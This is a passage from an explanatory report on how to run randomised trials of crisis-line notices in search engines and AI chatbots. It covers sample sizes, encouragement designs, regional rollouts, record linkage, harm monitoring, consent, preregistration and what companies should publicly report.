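| Suicide within a year, 1% reduction | 200 per 100,000 | 198 per 100,000 | 78 million |

The 1% reduction would occur if the notice led 1 person in 20 to make an extra contact and the contact cut that person's risk by 20%. This is optimistic, because 1 in 20 is ten times the increase in contact in the first row. With the first row's half-point increase, deaths would fall by 0.1%, and the trial would need nearly 8 billion people per group.

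The assumed death rate is plausible for people with frequent suicidal thoughts. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports a trial that randomised 18,882 American outpatients who had reported such thoughts on a depression questionnaire. Over 18 months, 45 of them died by self-harm, a rate of about 160 per 100,000 a year. The rate is probably lower among all people who search about suicide. If so, a trial measuring deaths would need to be even larger.

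A trial could easily include enough people to measure contact. The trial in the first row requires 27,600 people across both groups. If more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT, as NPR estimates, that many would do so in under five hours. But the trial in the third row would require 156 million people, more than nine times the number of Americans who seriously thought about suicide in 2025.

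Suicide attempts are more common than deaths, but a small effect on them would still be hard to detect. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan for the outpatient trial. The researchers expected about 4% of patients to attempt suicide within 18 months and planned for 6,500 people per group to detect a 25% reduction. Detecting a 1% reduction, from 4% to 3.96%, would take about 3.7 million people per group, even with the less demanding statistical settings used here.

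A small trial that finds no effect on suicide attempts provides almost no evidence that the effect is zero. *Adapting Caring Contacts for Veterans* followed 348 veterans through their health records and found too few suicidal events to analyse.

The realistic approach is to test each step in a separate study. One trial could measure how many more crisis-line contacts a notice produces, and another study could estimate how much a contact lowers the risk of self-harm. Multiplying the two results gives a rough estimate of the notice's effect. This assumes that people who call because of a notice benefit as much as the callers in the second study, which may not be true.

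### Giving everyone help and randomising the rest

The simplest workable trial shows everyone a crisis line's number and randomises the wording, the placement or the hand-off, meaning how the product connects the person to the service. For example, it could compare a number on the screen with an offer to place the call. The trial would run like this:

1. The company randomly assigns each account to a version and keeps it there, so that nobody sees both.
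2. The same software looks for signs of suicide risk in both groups.
3. When it finds them, everyone sees the crisis line's number, and one group also gets the new feature.
4. The crisis line counts the contacts from each group.
5. Researchers compare everyone who triggered the notice, including people who ignored it.

Many companies already have the tools for this. Koko ran its trial with the software it used to test features such as the app's colours.

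Step 5 matters because people who use a feature differ from people who ignore it. In the outpatient trial, 31% of patients offered one programme and 39% of those offered the other actively participated. Simon and colleagues planned to compare all patients by the group they were originally assigned to, and warned that an analysis limited to participants "would certainly be biased".

Researchers can also let people who are ready to call skip the trial. Under the plan Van der Burgt's organisation registered for the Dutch helpline trial, people who said they were likely to contact the helpline would go straight to its contact details. An AI company should do the same for anyone who says they are about to act on suicidal thoughts.

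This design shows which version leads to more contact, but not whether a notice is better than no notice. A company could test that without taking help away from anyone by showing notices on more searches, but only to randomly chosen users. In the 2021 tests, search engines often showed no crisis line when a search expressed despair without mentioning suicide. If that is still true, Google could start showing a notice for those searches to a random half of users and change nothing for the other half. The result would apply only to indirect searches, since people who mention suicide directly may respond differently.

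### Encouraging a random half to call

Researchers can't ethically keep suicidal people from calling a crisis line, but they can encourage a random half to call, leave everyone free to do so, and compare the two groups' outcomes to estimate the effect of calling. Statisticians call this random encouragement an instrumental variable.

Suppose that 100,000 people see a plain notice and another 100,000 also get an offer to connect them. In the plain-notice group, 2,000 people contact a crisis line and 40,000 still have suicidal thoughts a week later. In the group with the offer, 2,500 make contact and 39,900 still have suicidal thoughts. The offer has led to 500 added contacts and 100 fewer people with suicidal thoughts, so if the contacts explain the whole improvement, they helped 100 people out of 500:

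Effect of contact = difference in outcome ÷ difference in contact = −0.1% ÷ 0.5% = −20 percentage points

This calculation depends on four assumptions:

- Chance alone decides who gets the encouragement.
- The encouragement increases contact.
- It changes the outcome only by increasing contact.
- It doesn't put off anyone who would otherwise have called.

The third assumption is the most doubtful. If the offer itself comforted one person in every 1,000 enough to stop their suicidal thoughts, and the calls did nothing, the results would be the same. The risk is greater with a chatbot that spends ten messages persuading someone to call, because the conversation itself could help or upset them. The fourth assumption could fail if repeated prompts annoy people who were about to call so much that they don't.

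The estimate would also be very imprecise. Even with 200,000 people and complete follow-up, the margin of error around the 20 points would be about 86 points in either direction. If the encouragement raised contact by 10 points instead of half a point, the margin would shrink to about 4 points. This design is therefore worth using only with strong encouragement, perhaps a direct connection to a counsellor. Even then, it would measure the effect only for people who made contact because of the encouragement, not for those who would have called anyway.

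### Launching region by region

A company can also launch a notice in a few regions at a time, in random order, so that researchers can compare calls in regions that have it with calls in regions that don't have it yet. The trial of counsellor training at Lifeline centres used a random order in the same way.

The necessary American data exist. *Hindcasts and forecasts of suicide mortality in US* combined monthly suicide deaths in each state with logs of calls to the Lifeline. Researchers can estimate a caller's location from the first six digits of the phone number. Some people keep their number when they move, so some calls would be assigned to the wrong state. These errors would tend to make a notice's effect look smaller.

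The main advantage of counting all calls from a region is that the total includes people who see a notice and dial later from another phone. A celebrity's death or a national campaign would also affect regions still waiting for the notice, so researchers would be less likely to mistake its effect for the notice's. The main disadvantage is that call totals vary by chance, typically by about 100 in a state with 10,000 calls a month. Researchers couldn't distinguish a 1% increase from chance in any one month, so they would need data from many regions over many months. An effect on deaths would almost certainly be too small to find this way.

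### Letting crisis lines count arrivals

A crisis line can count the contacts from each version of a notice if each version has its own phone number and all the numbers lead to the same counsellors. Text services could use different code words, and chat services could use different links. The crisis line would send the company or researchers only the totals, without revealing who called. Each number must have the same routing and backup centres as the main line, because someone whose call fails could die.

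The calls that come through a notice may include some that would have been made without it. If one version brings 200 calls and a more prominent one brings 250, the extra 50 callers may be people who would otherwise have dialled 988 from memory. Counsellors could ask callers how they found the number and whether they had already planned to call, though some won't know. Combining separate phone numbers with a regional launch would be better, because researchers could see whether total calls rose or people just switched numbers.

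Crisis lines may already collect much of the other information researchers need. *Developing Recommendations to Improve Crisis Line Supports for Public Safety Personnel* describes records from Talk Suicide Canada, the country's national line until November 2023. The records included the time and length of each contact, the person's phone number and province, and the results of the suicide risk assessment. Researchers could use such records to separate real conversations from accidental calls and check whether the added callers were suicidal. Staff could also record whether the person worked in public safety, so the line could presumably have added a similar field for people who came from a notice.

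### Following people up

Crisis line records don't show whether someone talked to a friend, felt better the next day or avoided asking for help again, so researchers have to ask people directly. They should get permission before randomising anyone, because otherwise the notice could affect who agrees. Ideally they would ask for permission at a calm moment, such as when someone sets up an account.

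Some people will still not answer, so researchers should report the best and worst cases, like those given earlier for the Koko trial. Suppose 80% of each group answers, and contact among those who answer is 2% without the notice and 2.5% with it. The notice would then have raised contact by about 20 percentage points in the best case and lowered it by about 20 in the worst.

These worst-case bounds are wide, but researchers can add narrower ones based on a stated assumption. For example, if people who didn't answer were between half and twice as likely to make contact as people in the same group who answered, the true difference lies between −0.15 and +1.2 points. That range includes zero, so even a reader who accepts the assumption can't be sure that the notice helped. With an effect this small, the worst-case bounds would exclude zero only if fewer than about 1 in 200 people in the group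 without the notice failed to answer.

For outcomes this rare, crisis-line counts are therefore better than surveys. Surveys are more useful for common outcomes, such as distress the next day. Researchers could also try much harder to reach a random sample of the people who didn't answer, which would provide some evidence about the others who didn't.

### Linking to health and death records

Health and death records can show what happened to people who never answer a survey. *Circumstances of suicide after registration with a national digital mental health service* describes how researchers used such records to study MindSpot, a free Australian service. Of the 61,611 people who registered between 2013 and 2016, 59,033 (96%) agreed to research use of their records and gave enough information for linkage. A government institute then matched their details to the national death index.

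A trial of crisis notices could protect privacy by ensuring that no single organisation sees everything:

1. People agree to take part, and the company gives each of them a study number.
2. The company sends their names, dates of birth and study numbers to a trusted linkage centre, without any searches or conversations.
3. The centre finds matching hospital and death records.
4. The centre removes the names and dates of birth, then sends the study numbers and outcomes to the researchers.
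5. The company tells the researchers which study numbers got which version of the notice.

The fourth step is established practice. A data-linkage centre in Victoria, Australia, removed names, dates of birth and other identifiers from the records used in *Suicide among those who use mental health services* before researchers received them.

Linkage would miss people who don't agree to it, people who use a service anonymously and suicide attempts that never lead to medical care. Companies shouldn't expect 96% of people to agree, because MindSpot's users were signing up for health care and had a reason to give accurate details. Someone using a search engine may not have an account.

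If a notice persuades more people to seek treatment after harming themselves, hospital records will show a rise in self-harm even if actual self-harm hasn't risen. Researchers should therefore also report deaths and the most serious injuries, because those counts depend less on people's decisions to seek care.

### Why trials have to look for harm

The outpatient trial shows why researchers can't assume that a brief, well-meant offer is safe. It compared usual care with two optional programmes, delivered mainly through online messages. In one, a care manager checked patients' risk and helped arrange follow-up. The other was a short online course in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which has evidence of benefit in its full form. A coach supported patients on the course with encouraging messages.

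Care management didn't significantly change the risk of self-harm. Of the 6,227 patients offered the skills course, 206 harmed themselves, some fatally, compared with 162 of the 6,187 in usual care, a rate about 29% higher (97.5% confidence interval 2% to 64% higher). Some of the difference could be due to better recording, if the course led people to seek medical help. But the estimated increase was about as large for self-harm that led to hospital admission or death, where recording should matter less. That result could be due to chance.

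The result doesn't show that crisis notices are dangerous, because a notice takes seconds, while the course and its messages could continue for up to a year. It is more relevant to companies that offer self-help courses or repeated messages after someone mentions suicide. A test of those features should measure self-harm as well as how people feel when they finish.

Simon and colleagues also showed how to monitor a trial in which many people will attempt suicide whatever the researchers do. They expected several hundred attempts and couldn't have told by reviewing each one whether the programmes were responsible, so they planned for a statistician to compare the groups three times a year, starting 12 months after enrolment began, and report to an independent safety board. The board could stop a programme if patients offered it were clearly doing worse.

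An AI company could make some checks much sooner, looking each week for people who leave straight after a referral, say they feel worse or start hiding suicidal thoughts. Crisis lines could report how often emergency services visit callers without their consent and whether other callers wait longer. If the new version is causing serious harm, the company should switch everyone back to the old one.

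### Consent

If a trial asks everyone's permission first, its result might not apply to people who decline, because those willing to join a study of crisis notices may also be more willing to call a crisis line. Simon and colleagues therefore randomised all eligible patients without asking and sought consent only from those they offered a programme. They never contacted the patients in usual care.

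American rules allow this only when the research adds no more than minimal risk. Some of the officials involved doubted that a trial of suicidal patients could qualify. The researchers replied that the patients were already in danger and that only the extra danger from the study mattered. Patients in usual care would get the same treatment as they would have without the trial, and the others could refuse the offer. Ethics committees at all three health systems approved the plan.

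The same reasoning could support a trial of two notice designs that both give the crisis line's number. It wouldn't support removing an existing notice from half of users, because they would lose a notice they would otherwise have seen. It also wouldn't support linking someone's conversations to their health records, which needs explicit consent or an independent decision that the privacy risk is acceptable.

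Koko relied on users having accepted terms that allowed it to share their posts for research. A Harvard ethics board later approved the analysis of the anonymous data. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that how much people should know about experiments on health apps is unsettled. Few people read terms of service, so accepting them is weak evidence of consent. At a minimum, a company should get independent ethics approval before the trial starts, tell users publicly that it tests its crisis features, and offer an easy way to opt out.

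### Plans and results in public

Preregistration means publishing a trial's main outcome and planned analysis before the trial begins. The Dutch helpline trial was registered in July 2022, almost three months before it started, with use of the helpline link as the main outcome and people's stated likelihood of contacting the helpline as a secondary outcome. Only the stated likelihood improved, and the registration let readers see that the trial had not achieved its main aim.

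Without preregistration, a company can test many versions and publish only the best result. If it tests 40 redesigns that all do nothing, about two will show a statistically significant difference by chance, and one of those will be an apparent improvement. Publishing only that one would make a useless redesign look effective. Companies should preregister every trial of a crisis feature and publish all the results, including those that show no benefit or some harm.

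Publication also needs to be faster than in most medical research. The outpatient trial enrolled its first patients in March 2015 and published its results in February 2022. An AI company would have replaced its model many times in that period. Companies could run long trials of features that outlast a model, such as a direct connection to a crisis line, and repeat short trials of contact after major updates.

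### Independent access to company data

Outside researchers need access to more than the totals a company chooses to release. Microsoft supplied individual records for the main search-log study. A better arrangement would let independent researchers help design a trial, use a secure system to analyse records with names removed, and publish without the company's approval.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. Talk Suicide Canada's terms allowed it to share records with approved researchers after removing identifying details, but its successor has different terms. Simon and colleagues promised to release their trial data, without identifying details, when they published the main results. A university ethics board approved the audit of Ash's conversations, and an outside team with the same access could provide a more independent check.

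New research is starting but doesn't yet fill the gap. The French trial planned by Morgiève and colleagues should show whether professional support works better than a list of resources. Kelly, Franz and colleagues reviewed existing studies of chatbot replies in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026) and called for research that follows people up to see how the replies affect them. Nepal and colleagues also want experiments on whether different responses to a refusal lead people to seek help.

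### What companies should report

A useful public report would go well beyond the referral counts that California will require. It would contain at least the following:

- how many people triggered a notice, how many times the notice appeared, and the estimated rates of missed cases and false alarms
- the exact wording and placement of the notice, the model version, and the date of every change
- how many people clicked and, separately, how many reached a counsellor according to the crisis service
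- how many contacts were added compared with a randomised group, as an absolute difference with a confidence interval
- how many people the company assigned to each group, how many it lost track of, and how far the missing people could change the result
- harms, including self-harm, emergency visits without consent, and people who became more distressed or stopped seeking help
- results by language, age and level of risk, where the groups are large enough to protect privacy
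- the preregistered plan, any departures from it, and the results of every completed trial
- who paid for the research, who analysed it, and how outside researchers can get the data
- for any trial that found no effect, the range of benefits and harms that its results cannot rule out
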